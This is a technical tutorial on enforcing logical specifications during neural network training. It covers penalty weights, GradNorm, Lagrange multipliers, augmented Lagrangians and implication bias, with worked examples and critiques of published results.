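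A penalty is exact if, at some finite weight, minimising the data loss plus the weighted penalty solves the constrained problem. *Penalty and Augmented Lagrangian Methods*, a textbook chapter on constrained optimisation, states that the sum of the unsquared violations is exact once its weight exceeds the largest Lagrange multiplier. A multiplier measures how fast the lowest achievable data loss falls as the limit is loosened. In the one-weight example, raising the limit from 1 to 1.01 lowers that loss by about 0.0083, so the multiplier is 0.83, the threshold in the table. The squared penalty is generally inexact at every finite weight.

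Raising λ reduces the remaining violation of a squared penalty, but it forces gradient descent to take smaller steps. At λ = 1,000, the slope of the sum changes about 2,400 times as fast as that of the data loss alone, and gradient descent diverges unless its step size is below 0.001. The textbook chapter describes the same difficulty for problems with many variables, where the sum becomes very steep in some directions and stays shallow in others.

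DL2 is exact for a single comparison and for comparisons joined by "and", since it adds their violations. Its product for "or" can make the penalty inexact. In the rule "f(1) ≤ 1 or f(0.5) ≤ 0.5", both parts hold when w ≤ 1 and fail by w − 1 and 0.5 · (w − 1) when w > 1. The product is 0.5 · (w − 1)², a squared penalty, and λ = 1 now leaves w at 1.45. If only one part is close to being true, the product still has a usable slope there, but the size of the slope depends on how badly the other part fails.

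A signed loss, as in STL or QLL, has a different weakness, because too large a weight λ moves its minimum past the limit and further from the data, while the minimum of the DL2 loss stays at the limit. For positive w, the signed value of the rule is w − 1, so the formula w = 2 − 1.2λ still applies below the limit. Only λ = 5/6 puts the minimum at the limit, w = 1. At λ = 1 the minimum is at w = 0.8, with a data loss of 0.6, and from λ = 5/3 upwards it is at w = 0.

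Even an exact penalty doesn't guarantee that training ends inside the allowed range. With λ = 1 and a step size of 0.1, gradient descent on the DL2 version never settles at w = 1. Instead, w overshoots to just below 1, the data loss pushes it back up to about 1.08, and it gradually falls again. About four steps in five end with the rule violated. Reducing the step size towards the end of training narrows this cycle. Training with a stricter limit of 0.9 keeps the whole cycle below 1.

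### When no fixed weight works

The one-weight example is convex, so training cannot get stuck in a local minimum that is worse than the global one. This is not guaranteed for neural networks. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that a weighted sum with fixed weights is often the wrong default when a requirement must hold. Their example is to minimise cos x for x between 0 and π/2, subject to sin x ≤ ε.

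Let ε be 0.5. The best allowed point is x = π/6, where cos x is 0.87. No λ gives this point, because the weighted sum cos x + λ · sin x always has its minimum at one end of the range. For λ below 1 the minimum is at x = π/2, which breaks the limit. For λ above 1 it is at x = 0, which is well within the limit but has the worst possible objective, cos x = 1.

This argument concerns sums that contain the signed value of the constraint. Ramirez and colleagues explicitly exempt penalties on the violation alone, and in their example the exemption is justified. The sum cos x + λ · max(sin x − 0.5, 0) is lowest at x = π/6 for every λ above 1.73. The textbook threshold is only 0.58 because the theorem guarantees only a local minimum, where the sum is lower than at nearby points. When λ is between 0.58 and 1.73, π/6 is a local minimum, but the sum is lower at π/2.

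Gradient descent can fail even when λ is above 1.73. With λ = 2 and a start at x = 1.4, the slope is negative, so x rises to π/2 and stays there. The sum there is 1, higher than the 0.87 at π/6. An engineer might conclude from this result that the objective and the constraint conflict and that λ should be larger, although a different starting point would solve the problem with the same λ.

### Why one λ means different things in different logics

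The logics differ in the range of their losses. A fuzzy loss never exceeds 1, a DL2 loss has no upper limit, and STL and QLL losses have no upper or lower limit. Cross-entropy has no upper limit either. If a classifier gives the correct label a probability of 0.001, its cross-entropy is 6.9, while a fuzzy loss with λ = 1 adds at most 1. Cross-entropy is never negative, so its range differs from that of QLL, although Flinkow and colleagues justify QLL's range by saying that cross-entropy covers the same numbers.

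The smallest sufficient λ also depends on the units of the outputs. Measuring the one-weight network's outputs in tenths makes all outputs and targets ten times larger. The violation then grows by a factor of 10 and the squared error by a factor of 100, so this λ rises from 0.83 to 8.3, even though the network and the rule haven't changed. Fuzzy comparisons divide the violation by the size of the numbers, so they don't change with the units, but the squared error still does.

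A drone controller from the 2025 framework paper shows how much the two losses can differ in scale. Its output lies between 0.181 and 0.193, and its typical error after ordinary training is 0.00036, so the mean squared error is about 0.00000013. One of the rules requires an output of at least 0.187, which the network can miss by up to 0.006. A violation of that size is about 46,000 times the data loss.

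The number of conditions also affects the loss differently across logics. Suppose 20 conditions joined by "and" each fail by 0.1 and have a fuzzy truth value of 0.9. A single such condition has a loss of 0.1 in every logic. The table shows the loss for all 20 combined, and how fast it falls when they all improve at the same rate.

| Logic | Loss for 20 conditions | Combined slope |
|---|---|---|
| DL2 | 2.00 | 20 |
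| Gödel | 0.10 | 1 |
| Łukasiewicz | 1.00 | 0 |
| Product | 0.88 | 2.7 |
| STL | 0.10 | 1 |
| QLL, p = 1 | 3.10 | 1 |

QLL has the largest loss in the table but only a twentieth of the slope of DL2. Gradient descent uses slopes, so matching the sizes of two losses is an unreliable way to choose λ.

In the 2023 paper, Flinkow and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with rules such as "a car is more similar to a truck than to a dog", and tried a range of λ values for each way of translating "if … then". They kept the value with the best combination of prediction and constraint accuracy. For the same rules and data, this was 0.4 for DL2, 0.8 for an implication from product logic, 6 for Łukasiewicz and 10 for another variant, called Goguen. Since 10 was the largest value tried, the best λ for Goguen may be higher. For a rule about road signs, the best value for DL2 was 7.

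According to the 2023 paper, a poorly chosen λ can make a translation with bad gradients look better than one with good gradients. In its experiments, accuracy rose and fell irregularly as λ increased, and short training runs did not reliably predict the best λ for long ones. Fischer and colleagues also used different values of λ for different constraints, from 0.01 to 0.2 in their experiments with fully labelled data.

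In one example from Ramirez and colleagues, finding a weight that removed half of a network's parameters, to within one percentage point, took seven complete training runs. They also point out that lowering the weight relaxes the requirement, even though it looks like routine tuning. A report of such training should therefore state the remaining violation, which is hard to infer from the weight λ alone.

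### Real conflict and avoidable conflict

At w = 1, the data loss of the one-weight network is 0.417. Of this, 0.333 comes from a conflict between the data and the rule, which the data point (1, 2) breaks. A larger network could remove the other 0.083.

Before training, engineers can check for real conflicts between the specification and the data by counting the data points that meet the condition P but whose labels violate Q. For robustness rules, they can look for differently labelled images whose regions overlap. If the correct label must keep the highest score throughout each region, an input in both regions would need two different labels to have the highest score.

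If the labels agree with the specification and accuracy still falls, the network or the training may be at fault. One rule in Flinkow and colleagues' 2026 experiments requires the score of the correct label, here a handwritten digit, to stay above a fixed threshold. Adding the same large number to all ten scores satisfies this rule without changing any classification, so the rule can't conflict with the data. Accuracy was almost identical for DL2 (97.6 per cent) and QLL (97.5 per cent), but the share of test images around which a verifier proved the rule was 24.2 per cent for DL2 and 93.4 per cent for QLL. Since QLL was about as accurate, DL2's low share was not due to a trade-off with accuracy.

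In one experiment in the 2025 framework paper, satisfaction is similar but accuracy differs. Flinkow and colleagues trained a network on MNIST, a data set of handwritten digits, with the rule that no output may change by more than 0.05 when each pixel changes by at most 0.3. The table also gives constraint accuracy, the share of random inputs that satisfy the rule, and constraint security, the share of test points around which an attack finds no violation.

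| Training | Prediction accuracy (%) | Constraint accuracy (%) | Constraint security (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data loss only | 99.30 | 85.64 | 0.49 |
| With DL2 | 96.96 | 98.08 | 92.38 |
| With fuzzy logic | 86.27 | 99.15 | 92.18 |

Both specification losses raised constraint security to about 92 per cent, but accuracy fell by 2.3 percentage points with DL2 and by 13 with fuzzy logic. Most of the drop with fuzzy logic was therefore avoidable. In the baseline, 86 per cent of random inputs satisfied the rule although the attack succeeded almost everywhere, so random inputs are a poor test of whether a network satisfies the rule.

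### Accuracy lost in the 2024 comparison

In their 2024 comparison, Flinkow and colleagues used PGD to search for counterexamples around each image and trained on the results. Both this study and the 2025 paper used GradNorm, which adjusts the loss weights during training, so their results don't correspond to a single fixed λ. The table compares training on data alone with the logic that did best overall on each task. Constraint accuracy is the share of tested cases in which the constraint held.

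| Data and constraint | Training | Prediction accuracy (%) | Constraint accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road signs, groups | Data loss only | 56.73 | 22.15 |
| | With Gödel logic | 34.76 | 99.39 |
| CIFAR-100, groups | Data loss only | 32.16 | 45.49 |
| | With product logic | 25.62 | 72.75 |
| CIFAR-10, similar classes | Data loss only | 59.50 | 72.15 |
| | With Łukasiewicz logic | 54.34 | 97.38 |

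The drop of 22 percentage points on road signs was the smallest for any logic on that task. The constraint groups similar signs, such as speed limits, and requires each group's total probability to be at most 2 per cent or at least 98 per cent at every input within a radius of 0.6 of the image. Because a network's output changes continuously, a group's probability can't jump between these two ranges, so it must stay low or stay high throughout the region. If the regions around two signs from different groups overlap, no network can satisfy the constraint around both and also put each sign firmly in its own group. With pixel values from 0 to 1, a uniformly grey image would lie in every region, so this conflict would arise for every pair of signs from different groups. On a wider scale of pixel values, the regions overlap less.

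The 2023 paper applied a similar group rule to road signs, but only at the images themselves. DL2 raised constraint accuracy from 49.97 to 77.25 per cent and lowered prediction accuracy only from 89.93 to 88.16 per cent. The two set-ups differ in other ways, but the comparison suggests that including the regions around the images causes most of the drop in prediction accuracy in the 2024 paper. Poor training may also contribute, since the 2024 baseline of 56.73 per cent is low for this data set. Fischer and colleagues list 98.5 per cent on it for a network of the same type.

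On CIFAR-100, Łukasiewicz logic kept prediction accuracy slightly above the baseline but lowered constraint accuracy from 45.49 to 14.41 per cent, probably because of how it treats "or". The limits were 9 and 91 per cent, so a group probability of 50 per cent clearly breaks the rule. But at that probability the rule's two comparisons have truth values of 0.305 and 0.709. These add up to more than 1, so Łukasiewicz logic assigns a loss of 0, and the specification loss does not push the probability away from 50 per cent. With the stricter limits for road signs, the rule's truth value at the same probability is only 0.75, and the logic improved constraint accuracy.

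The choice of logic mattered for CIFAR-10 as well. Łukasiewicz logic cost about five percentage points of prediction accuracy, while DL2 cost 29.

For a robustness rule on MNIST, constraint accuracy rose from 32.37 to 95.42 per cent with DL2 and to 96.58 per cent with fuzzy logic, without hurting prediction accuracy. Flinkow and colleagues attribute this to the easy data set. But the rule allowed the outputs to change by only 0.01 within a radius of 0.8 around each input. If pixel values ran from 0 to 1, all these regions would again contain the same grey image, and a network that satisfied the rule everywhere would have to give nearly the same output for every digit. So either the pixel values covered a wider range, which is common, or the search missed many violations.

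### Four rules for a drone controller

The drone controller in the 2025 paper steers a small glider along a straight line by shifting its centre of mass. Flinkow and colleagues trained it separately on four rules:

1. Far above the line, the drone must pitch down.
2. Close to the line and at a suitable angle, the output must stay in a middle range.
3. Just above the line, pitching down quickly and moving fast, the drone must pitch up.
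4. Close to the line, the output may change by at most 0.3 times the change in the input.

Training with the data loss alone gave a root mean squared error of 0.00036. The table shows the results with DL2.

| Rule | Error with DL2 | Constraint security, data loss only (%) | Constraint security with DL2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00066 | 34.38 | 98.44 |
| 2 | 0.00104 | 0 | 95.31 |
| 3 | 0.00123 | 0 | 95.31 |
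| 4 | 0.00185 | 0 | 71.88 |

The error grew by a factor of 1.8 to 5.1. For the fourth rule, fuzzy logic reached a constraint security of 93.75 per cent, but its error was 0.00217, or 18 per cent of the controller's output range. Neither logic is clearly better for this rule, since one follows the data more closely and the other follows the rule more closely.

The third rule may conflict with the data. Trained with the data loss alone, the controller fitted its test data well but satisfied this rule on none of the random inputs. Either the training data show the opposite behaviour or they contain few examples of this situation. Checking the training targets in this region against the rule would show which.

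All the percentages for the drone are multiples of 1/64, so they probably come from 64 test cases. The difference between DL2's 95.31 per cent and fuzzy logic's 92.19 per cent on the third rule would then be only two cases.

### How far to trust these figures

The figures from the 2024 comparison and the 2025 paper come from attacks or samples rather than proofs, so the true satisfaction rates may be lower. A weak attack can also hide a trade-off between satisfying the constraint and predicting accurately. Fischer and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network to stay confident in the correct label when every pixel changes by up to 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1. They report that constraint accuracy rose from 0 to 99.95 per cent while prediction accuracy stayed at 92.18 per cent. De Palma's teacher network, trained against changes about a tenth as large, reached only 78.2 per cent accuracy. It is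 more plausible that Fischer's seven-step search missed most violations than that the network became robust without losing accuracy. The rule as printed is also impossible to satisfy, because it requires the logarithm of a probability to exceed 0.52, and such a logarithm is never positive.

The way the results were selected makes them somewhat more optimistic. The 2024 comparison reports the best of the last ten epochs (passes through the training data), judged by the product of prediction accuracy and constraint accuracy. The 2025 paper does the same for MNIST but includes constraint security in the product. Both papers therefore selected a network using the same figures they reported. The product also assumes a particular trade-off, since a network with 40 per cent prediction accuracy and full constraint accuracy scores the same as one with 80 and 50 per cent. For road signs, the Gödel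 network scores almost three times as high as the baseline on this measure, although it misclassifies nearly two thirds of the signs.

### When a specification improves accuracy

A specification can add information that the labels lack. Fischer and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes form 20 groups such as people and trees. They used labels for only 20 per cent of the training images, left another 60 per cent unlabelled and kept the rest for validation. They applied the data loss to the labelled images and a DL2 loss, with λ = 0.6, to the unlabelled ones. The DL2 loss required the total probability of each group to be close to 0 or 1.

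| Training | Prediction accuracy (%) | Constraint accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Data loss only | 45.20 | 74.80 |
| With DL2 on unlabelled images | 47.40 | 90.85 |

The labels can't contradict this rule, because every image belongs to exactly one group. The rule also lets the network learn from unlabelled images, which the data loss doesn't use. It pushes the network to commit to one group without specifying which, and a network that has learned from the labelled images will often favour the correct group already. The gain of 2.2 percentage points is modest, and Fischer and colleagues don't report how much results vary over repeated runs.

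## Adjusting the balance during training

A fixed weight λ doesn't adjust as the gradients it balances change during training, so adaptive methods recompute it. GradNorm and gradient-norm ratios keep the influence of the two losses in proportion whether or not the network satisfies the specification, so they can leave a violation in place indefinitely. Lagrange multiplier methods raise λ while the network violates the specification and lower it when the network satisfies the specification by a margin.

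### GradNorm

Chen, Badrinarayanan and colleagues (2017), in *GradNorm*, designed their method for networks that learn several tasks at once, such as estimating depth and labelling objects in the same image. With a data loss and a specification loss, each loss gets its own weight, and every training step adjusts both weights as follows:

1. Compute the norm of each loss's gradient (the square root of the sum of its squared slopes) and multiply it by that loss's weight. Call the results G.
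2. Divide each loss by its value at the start of training, then divide both quotients by their mean. The result, r, is above 1 for the loss that has fallen less.
3. Give each loss a target, which is the mean of the two G values times r^k.
4. Change the weights by one gradient step that brings each G closer to its target, treating the targets as constants.
5. Rescale the weights so that they add up to 2.

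The exponent k determines how strongly the method favours the slower loss. Chen and colleagues used 0.12 for very similar tasks and 1.5 for different ones.

GradNorm needs a separate backward pass, the computation that produces the slopes, for each loss. Chen and colleagues limited this pass to the last layer that the tasks share, which added about 5 per cent to the training time. The search for counterexamples usually adds far more time, since a twenty-step search needs twenty backward passes. On a data set of room images, they trained 100 networks with fixed, randomly chosen loss weights, and none did as well as the GradNorm network after the same number of steps. But none of these tasks had a limit that the network had to satisfy.

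In the one-weight example, the data loss is lowest at w = 2 and the specification requires w ≤ 1. Suppose training starts at w = 3 with k = 1, and GradNorm always meets its targets exactly. Between 1 and 2 the two losses have opposing gradients, so w stops where the weighted gradients have the same norm. The targets are then equal too, so both losses have fallen to the same fraction of their starting values. This happens at w = 1.5, where each loss is a quarter of its starting value and the output still exceeds the limit by 0.5. The size of the remaining violation depends on where training starts, since a start at w = 4 leads to a stop at w = 1.33.

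Step 2 also assumes positive losses. If the network satisfies the specification from the start, its DL2 loss is zero and the division fails. STL and QLL losses can become negative, and then r no longer measures progress.

Flinkow and colleagues documented a worse failure in their 2024 comparison. While they trained a network on the MNIST robustness rule, the weight of the specification loss kept falling and eventually became negative. Some time later, constraint accuracy dropped sharply. With a negative weight, gradient descent increases the violation instead of reducing it.

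The update rule doesn't prevent weights from becoming negative. The slope in step 4 doesn't shrink as G approaches its target, so a step can carry a small weight past zero. The norm of a weighted gradient is the same for a weight of 0.1 and a weight of −0.1, so if G is too small when the weight is negative, GradNorm makes the weight more negative.

Flinkow and colleagues attribute the failure to a task too easy to improve further, and cite a problem reported by Chen and colleagues. In Chen's experiments, however, the method tended to raise the weight of a task that had stopped improving. The two accounts are consistent if the data loss was the one that had stopped improving on MNIST. Its weight would rise, and because the weights add up to 2, the weight of the other loss would fall. Flinkow and colleagues advise stopping training before this point. A lower limit on both weights, such as 0.01,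 addresses the cause more directly.

Chen and colleagues also averaged each weight over a GradNorm run and trained a new network with these averages as fixed weights, which worked about as well as GradNorm. For a specification, this method gives a reasonable first guess for λ, which the engineer can then raise until the violation disappears.

### Gradient-norm ratios

In their 2026 study of QLL, Flinkow and colleagues used a simpler rule:

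λ = a · ‖data gradient‖ / ‖specification gradient‖

The double bars stand for the norm. In every experiment a was 0.5, so the weighted specification gradient always had half the norm of the data gradient. Multiplying the specification loss by 10 divides λ by 10 and leaves the training step unchanged. This removes much of the difference in scale between logics, so the study could compare them without tuning λ for each one. The method requires a separate backward pass for each loss.

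In the one-weight example, the rule always returns w to 2, the value that fits the data. For w between 1 and 2, the data gradient raises w and the specification gradient lowers it with a times the strength. At w = 1.2 and a step size of 0.1, the data gradient alone would raise w by 0.067. With a = 0.5, w still rises by 0.033 and then continues back to 2. With a = 1, the gradients cancel and w stays where it is. Only a value of a above 1 moves w down to the limit.

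A large network has more freedom, because its two gradients are rarely exact opposites. For that, they would have to point in opposite directions in every one of thousands or millions of coordinates. If θ is the angle between them, a small enough step lowers the specification loss whenever

cos θ > −a

With a = 0.5, this holds for every angle below 120 degrees. The data loss falls at any angle if a is below 1.

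Exact opposition does matter at the end of training, however. When the best weights that satisfy the specification have been reached and the data loss can be lowered further only by violating it, the two gradients point in exactly opposite directions. With a below 1, they can't cancel, and training continues into the violation. The balancing rule with a below 1 therefore suits networks that can both fit the data and satisfy the specification. When these goals conflict, a has to be above 1.

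The ratio is undefined when the specification gradient is zero, which happens with DL2 and the fuzzy logics once every input in the batch satisfies the formula. λ can also become very large just before that point. If only one image in a batch of 512 still violates the rule, the average specification gradient is roughly 1/512 of what it would be if all 512 did, so λ becomes about 512 times as large and that one image gets as much influence as a whole batch. A program should therefore cap λ and set it to zero when the specification gradient vanishes. Flinkow and colleagues' main text describes λ as lying between 0 and 1, but their formula has no upper limit, so anyone who reproduces the method should check what the code does.

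### Lagrange multipliers

A Lagrange multiplier is a weight that responds to the violation itself. Let g be the signed violation. Ramirez and colleagues describe the basic method, which alternates two updates:

λ ← max(0, λ + η · g)

weights ← weights − step size · (data gradient + λ · gradient of g)

λ usually starts at 0, and η is its own step size. In the one-weight example g is w − 1. The table shows a run that starts at w = 2, with both step sizes set to 0.1.

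| Step | λ | w |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 22 | 1.21 | 0.97 |
| 33 | 1.05 | 0.77 |
| 67 | 0.79 | 1.05 |
| 101 | 0.84 | 0.99 |

λ settles at 5/6, or about 0.83, which is the smallest fixed weight that satisfies this specification. The engineer doesn't have to know this number in advance. But λ keeps rising until w reaches the limit, by which time it is too high, so w overshoots and the run oscillates. If training stopped at step 67, the network would violate the rule. An η below about 0.018 prevents the oscillation in this example, though nobody can calculate that threshold for a real network.

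The update of λ must use the signed violation. The DL2 loss is never negative, so if it were used instead, λ could never fall, and every violation the search found would raise it permanently.

A local specification applies separately to each data point, so a single multiplier λ based on the average signed violation can fall while the rule still fails at some points. For example, if the rule fails by 0.5 at one point and holds with a margin of 1 at another, the average is −0.25 and λ falls. One remedy is to use a separate multiplier for each point. Another is to average only the positive violations and let λ fall when that average is below a small tolerance, such as 0.01.

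### Augmented Lagrangians

The augmented Lagrangian method damps the oscillation by adding a squared penalty. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise*, give the objective, which for a single inequality is

data loss + (max(0, λ + c·g)² − λ²) / (2c)

Its gradient equals the data gradient plus max(0, λ + c·g) times the gradient of g. The current violation therefore adds to the weight on the gradient of g immediately, while λ builds up more slowly from past violations. With c = 2 and the same step sizes as before, w falls to 1.09 after 22 steps and 1.004 after 101. Because w stays above the limit of 1 as it approaches it, training should use a slightly stricter limit than the real one.

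A very large c also causes problems. At c = 20, the first step moves w from 2 to about 0, and later steps keep jumping across the limit. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien show more generally that stronger damping reduces oscillation but can make the problem ill-conditioned, meaning much steeper in some directions than in others.

The classic version, called the method of multipliers, minimises this objective over the weights, then adds c·g to λ, and repeats. With c = 1, the first four rounds end at w = 1.45, 1.21, 1.09 and 1.04. A squared penalty alone would stay at 1.45 for the same c, because its slope is weak near the limit. The multiplier makes up for that weak slope, so c can stay moderate.

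Many deep-learning programs use another form of damping, PI control, named after the proportional-integral controllers of engineering. It adds a term to the update of λ:

λ ← max(0, λ + η · g + ω · (g − previous g))

When the violation is shrinking, the last term is negative and slows the rise of λ before it overshoots. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien proved that for equality constraints this method produces the same sequence of weights as gradient steps on the augmented Lagrangian, and that for inequalities both methods converge to the same solutions. The result covers training that takes one gradient step between updates of λ. For several steps, they recommend the explicit augmented Lagrangian.

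These convergence theorems don't apply directly to neural networks trained on specifications. They assume twice-differentiable functions, but ReLUs and worst-case violations have kinks. They also guarantee convergence only from a starting point close enough to a strict solution, one that is better than every other allowed point nearby. Neural networks often have no strict solutions. For f(x) = a·b·x, every pair of weights with a·b = 1 computes the same function, so the best solutions form a curve. Small batches also make the measured violation noisy, and a weak search for the worst case makes it too low, so λ settles too early.

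### Multipliers and penalties in experiments

Ramirez and colleagues compared multipliers against fixed weights on a classification task in which the average predicted probability of one class had to be at least 70 per cent. They tried 20 fixed weights spanning six orders of magnitude, and none came within a percentage point of the target. The 14 smallest gave averages of 54 per cent or less, and the other six gave 75 per cent or more. When they used the same 20 numbers as step sizes for λ, 15 reached the target. Those 15 runs had an accuracy of 84 per cent, compared with 74 per cent for the fixed weight that came closest to the target. The multiplier added about 5 per cent to the training time, and under 2 per cent in a larger experiment.

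Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that a finer search between 1 and 2.15 might have found a good fixed weight. The test is good evidence that η is easier to tune than λ. It is weaker evidence about specifications with "for every", because the constraint was a single average that the program could compute directly.

*Universal Image Restoration via Internalized Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar result for networks that repair damaged images. Strong fixed penalties interfered with the main task more than learnable multipliers did.

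In *Neural Slack Variables for Shape Constraints*, Wiedemann, Jacquier and Gonon (2026) ran a test closer to formal specifications. They trained a small network on 100 noisy data points, with the rule that its output must never fall as its single input rises. They enforced the rule at 200 inputs during training and checked it at 10,000 afterwards. The table shows the results of 100 runs per method.

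| Method | Runs with no violation found | Inputs in violation (%) | Mean error on the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data loss only | 0 | 24 | 0.078 |
| Penalty | 2 | 0.60 | 0.092 |
| Lagrange multipliers | 2 | 2.0 | 0.091 |
| Augmented Lagrangian | 73 | 0.48 | 0.093 |
| Neural slack variables | 100 | 0 | 0.096 |
| Monotonic architecture | 100 | 0 | 0.085 |

Plain multipliers did no better than the penalty, whose weight the program adjusted according to the largest violation. Wiedemann and colleagues attribute both failures to what they call constraint drift. Neither method provides a gradient where the rule holds comfortably, so later steps on the data loss can break the rule again, and training corrects the violation only after it occurs.

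Their own method trains a second network whose output is always positive, and penalises the squared difference between this output and the slope of the main network. The second network is too small to match the slope perfectly, so some gradient remains even where the rule holds. The method took about 40 per cent longer than the penalty and had the largest error on the data. The monotonic architecture, which can't represent a falling function, was faster and had a smaller error, but such architectures exist for only a few kinds of rule.

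The methods differ less than the number of successful runs suggests. With the penalty, the worst violation in each run averaged only 0.0003. Training required a slope of at least 0.000001, and raising this margin to 0.001 might have removed many of these violations.

### Gradient projection

Gradient projection changes the direction of the gradients instead of their weights. If the data gradient d and the specification gradient s point in conflicting directions, so that their dot product d·s is negative, the program replaces d with

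d − (d·s / ‖s‖²) · s

The projection removes the part of the data gradient d that opposes the specification gradient s. For example, if a network has two weights, with d = (2, 1) and s = (−1, 0), the dot product is −2 and the projected data gradient is (0, 1). Adding s gives the combined gradient (−1, 1). A small step against this gradient lowers the specification loss but raises the data loss, so this version gives the specification priority.

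The symmetric version, known as PCGrad, also removes from s the part that opposes d, which leaves (−0.2, 0.4). The combined gradient is then (−0.2, 1.4), and a small step lowers both losses. The program must compute a full gradient for each loss, which takes two backward passes and more memory.

With a single weight, a symmetric projection reduces opposing gradients to zero, so w can stop anywhere between 1 and 2. The same happens in larger networks wherever the gradients are exactly opposed, whether or not the specification holds. Giving the specification priority avoids this, and w in the one-weight example then falls to 1 and hovers there.

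### Schedules

A schedule changes the objective during training. The simplest schedule starts with the data loss alone and raises λ step by step. Wiedemann and colleagues note that this suits inexact penalties such as the squared violation. A schedule can also respond to results, for example by raising the penalty coefficient only when the violation has not fallen enough since the last check.

Another option is to enlarge the input region gradually. If the one-weight rule covers only inputs from 0 to 0.5, w = 2 satisfies it and the rule does not conflict with the data. For inputs from 0 to r, the largest allowed weight is 1/r. Raising r from 0.5 to 1 lowers this limit from 2 to 1, and w can decrease with it while violating the rule only slightly at any time. Training has to continue for a while at r = 1, because a network that satisfies the rule for r = 0.9 can still have w = 1.11.

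Starting with the data can also leave training stuck. In the earlier cosine example, minimising cos x alone leads to x = π/2, where the slope of the constraint is zero. After that, no value of λ moves x, and a multiplier would grow forever even though the constraint is easy to satisfy. When a schedule that starts with the data fails, one that starts with the specification is therefore worth trying.

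### Diagnosing a failed run

Ramirez and colleagues observe that a multiplier that never stops growing is often a sign that a constraint cannot be satisfied. For example, if one rule requires f(1) ≤ 1 and another requires f(1) ≥ 1.2, the two signed violations always add to 0.2. With η = 0.1, the sum of the two multipliers then grows by at least 0.02 per step, whatever the network does. But a zero gradient can also keep a multiplier growing, as in the cosine example, so the table lists several causes for each problem.

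| Symptom | Likely causes | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Specification loss flat at zero | The rule holds at the inputs the search finds; the search is too weak; the logic gives a false formula a loss of zero | Run a stronger search with a signed loss, and evaluate the formula with the ordinary maximum and minimum |
| Specification loss stuck above zero | λ is too small; a is below 1 and the gradients oppose each other; the slope is zero although the formula is false | Print the norms of both gradients and the angle between them; raise λ or a; change the logic if the slope is zero |
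| Weight growing without limit | The rules contradict each other; the network is too small; the specification gradient is zero; λ follows a loss that is never negative | Train on the specification alone to see whether the violation disappears; restart from other weights; update λ with the signed violation or a tolerance |
| Weight below zero | GradNorm has overshot | Return to an earlier saved network and set a positive lower limit |
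| Accuracy collapsing | The labels contradict the rule; λ has overshot or the gradient ratio has become very large; the region has grown too fast | Check the labels against the rule; cap λ; enlarge the region more slowly |
| The two losses alternating | The multiplier has too little damping; the penalty switches on and off at the limit | Lower η or add an augmented term; reduce the step size towards the end of training |
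| Small violations at the end | The gradient vanishes once the rule holds; w approaches the limit from the wrong side | Train with a stricter limit or a signed loss |

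## Satisfying the formula without the intended behaviour

A network can satisfy its specification and perform well on its data without behaving as intended. A formula can be satisfied in several ways, and gradient descent follows the steepest slope, even if that leads to an unintended one. The data loss rules out only the ways that harm performance on the labelled examples.

### Making the premise false

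"If A then B" is true whenever A is false. This is harmless in a specification of the form "for every x, P(x) implies Q(f(x))", because P describes the input, which training cannot change. It becomes a problem when the network itself computes the premise, as in "if the network reports a raven, it must also report something black", because training can then satisfy the formula by making the premise false.

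The Reichenbach implication, which belongs to product logic, gives an if-then rule the truth value 1 − x + x·y, where x and y are the truth values of the premise and the conclusion. The loss is x·(1 − y), so gradient descent lowers the premise in proportion to 1 − y and raises the conclusion in proportion to x. The premise changes faster than the conclusion whenever x + y is below 1.

If the steps are small and act directly on x and y, the slopes also determine the end point. The squares x² and (1 − y)² shrink at the same rate, so their difference stays constant, and the smaller of x and 1 − y reaches zero first.

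| Premise and conclusion at the start | Downward push on premise | Upward push on conclusion | Premise and conclusion at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.57 and 1 |
| 0.6 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.33 and 1 |
| 0.5 and 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0 and 0.67 |
| 0.05 and 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 and 0.05 |

In the second row, an example from *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators* (2020), training makes the conclusion true but still reduces confidence in the raven by almost half. The last row represents an input unrelated to the rule. Its loss is only 0.0475, but it pushes the premise down almost as strongly as any input can. Most inputs in a data set are irrelevant to any one rule, and their effects on the premise add up.

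*Reduced Implication-bias Logic Loss for Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (He, Dai and Li, 2022) calls this tendency implication bias and finds it in all the common fuzzy implications it examines. The paper demonstrates it with points in four clusters, each with its own colour and shape. The network had labels for the shapes and a single rule linking "blue" and "circle". Before training with the rule, the network predicted the colours correctly, but afterwards it never predicted blue. In one run it also got shapes wrong, although the data loss covered them.

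Their remedy gives less weight to inputs with a small loss, for example by squaring each loss. In the last row of the table, squaring cuts the push on the premise from 0.95 to 0.09. They tested this on photographs arranged as sums, with each class standing for a digit and one labelled photograph per class. Accuracy was 86 per cent, compared with 19 per cent for the ordinary fuzzy loss. On CIFAR-100, with rules such as "a shark is a fish", the gain was less than one percentage point. Those rules give little information about how to correct a wrong class, so reweighting can't help much.

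Lowering the premise's truth value is often the right correction, however. For the rule "all ravens are black", *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Implications* (van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen, 2020) points out that far more things are neither black nor ravens than are ravens. A network that reports a white raven has therefore more probably mistaken another white object for a raven than misjudged a raven's colour. So a fall in how often the network judges the premise true over the whole data set is not evidence of a shortcut. The useful check is to compare how often it does so before and after training on inputs where a person says the premise is true.

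### Learning a digit from a rule

In *Learning with Logical Constraints but without Shortcut Satisfaction*, Li, Liu and colleagues ran this check on handwritten digits. They removed the labels of all sixes from the training data and instead supplied the rule that an image is a 6 if it is a 9 when turned upside down. The last three columns of the table refer to the sixes in the test set.

| Training | Accuracy (%) | Rule holds (%) | Premise false (%) | Conclusion true (%) |
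|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data loss only | 89.4 | 27.4 | 27.4 | 0.0 |
| With semantic loss | 85.5 | 97.0 | 97.0 | 0.0 |
| With DL2 | 89.3 | 91.3 | 91.3 | 0.0 |
| With their method | 98.8 | 98.9 | 49.7 | 97.7 |

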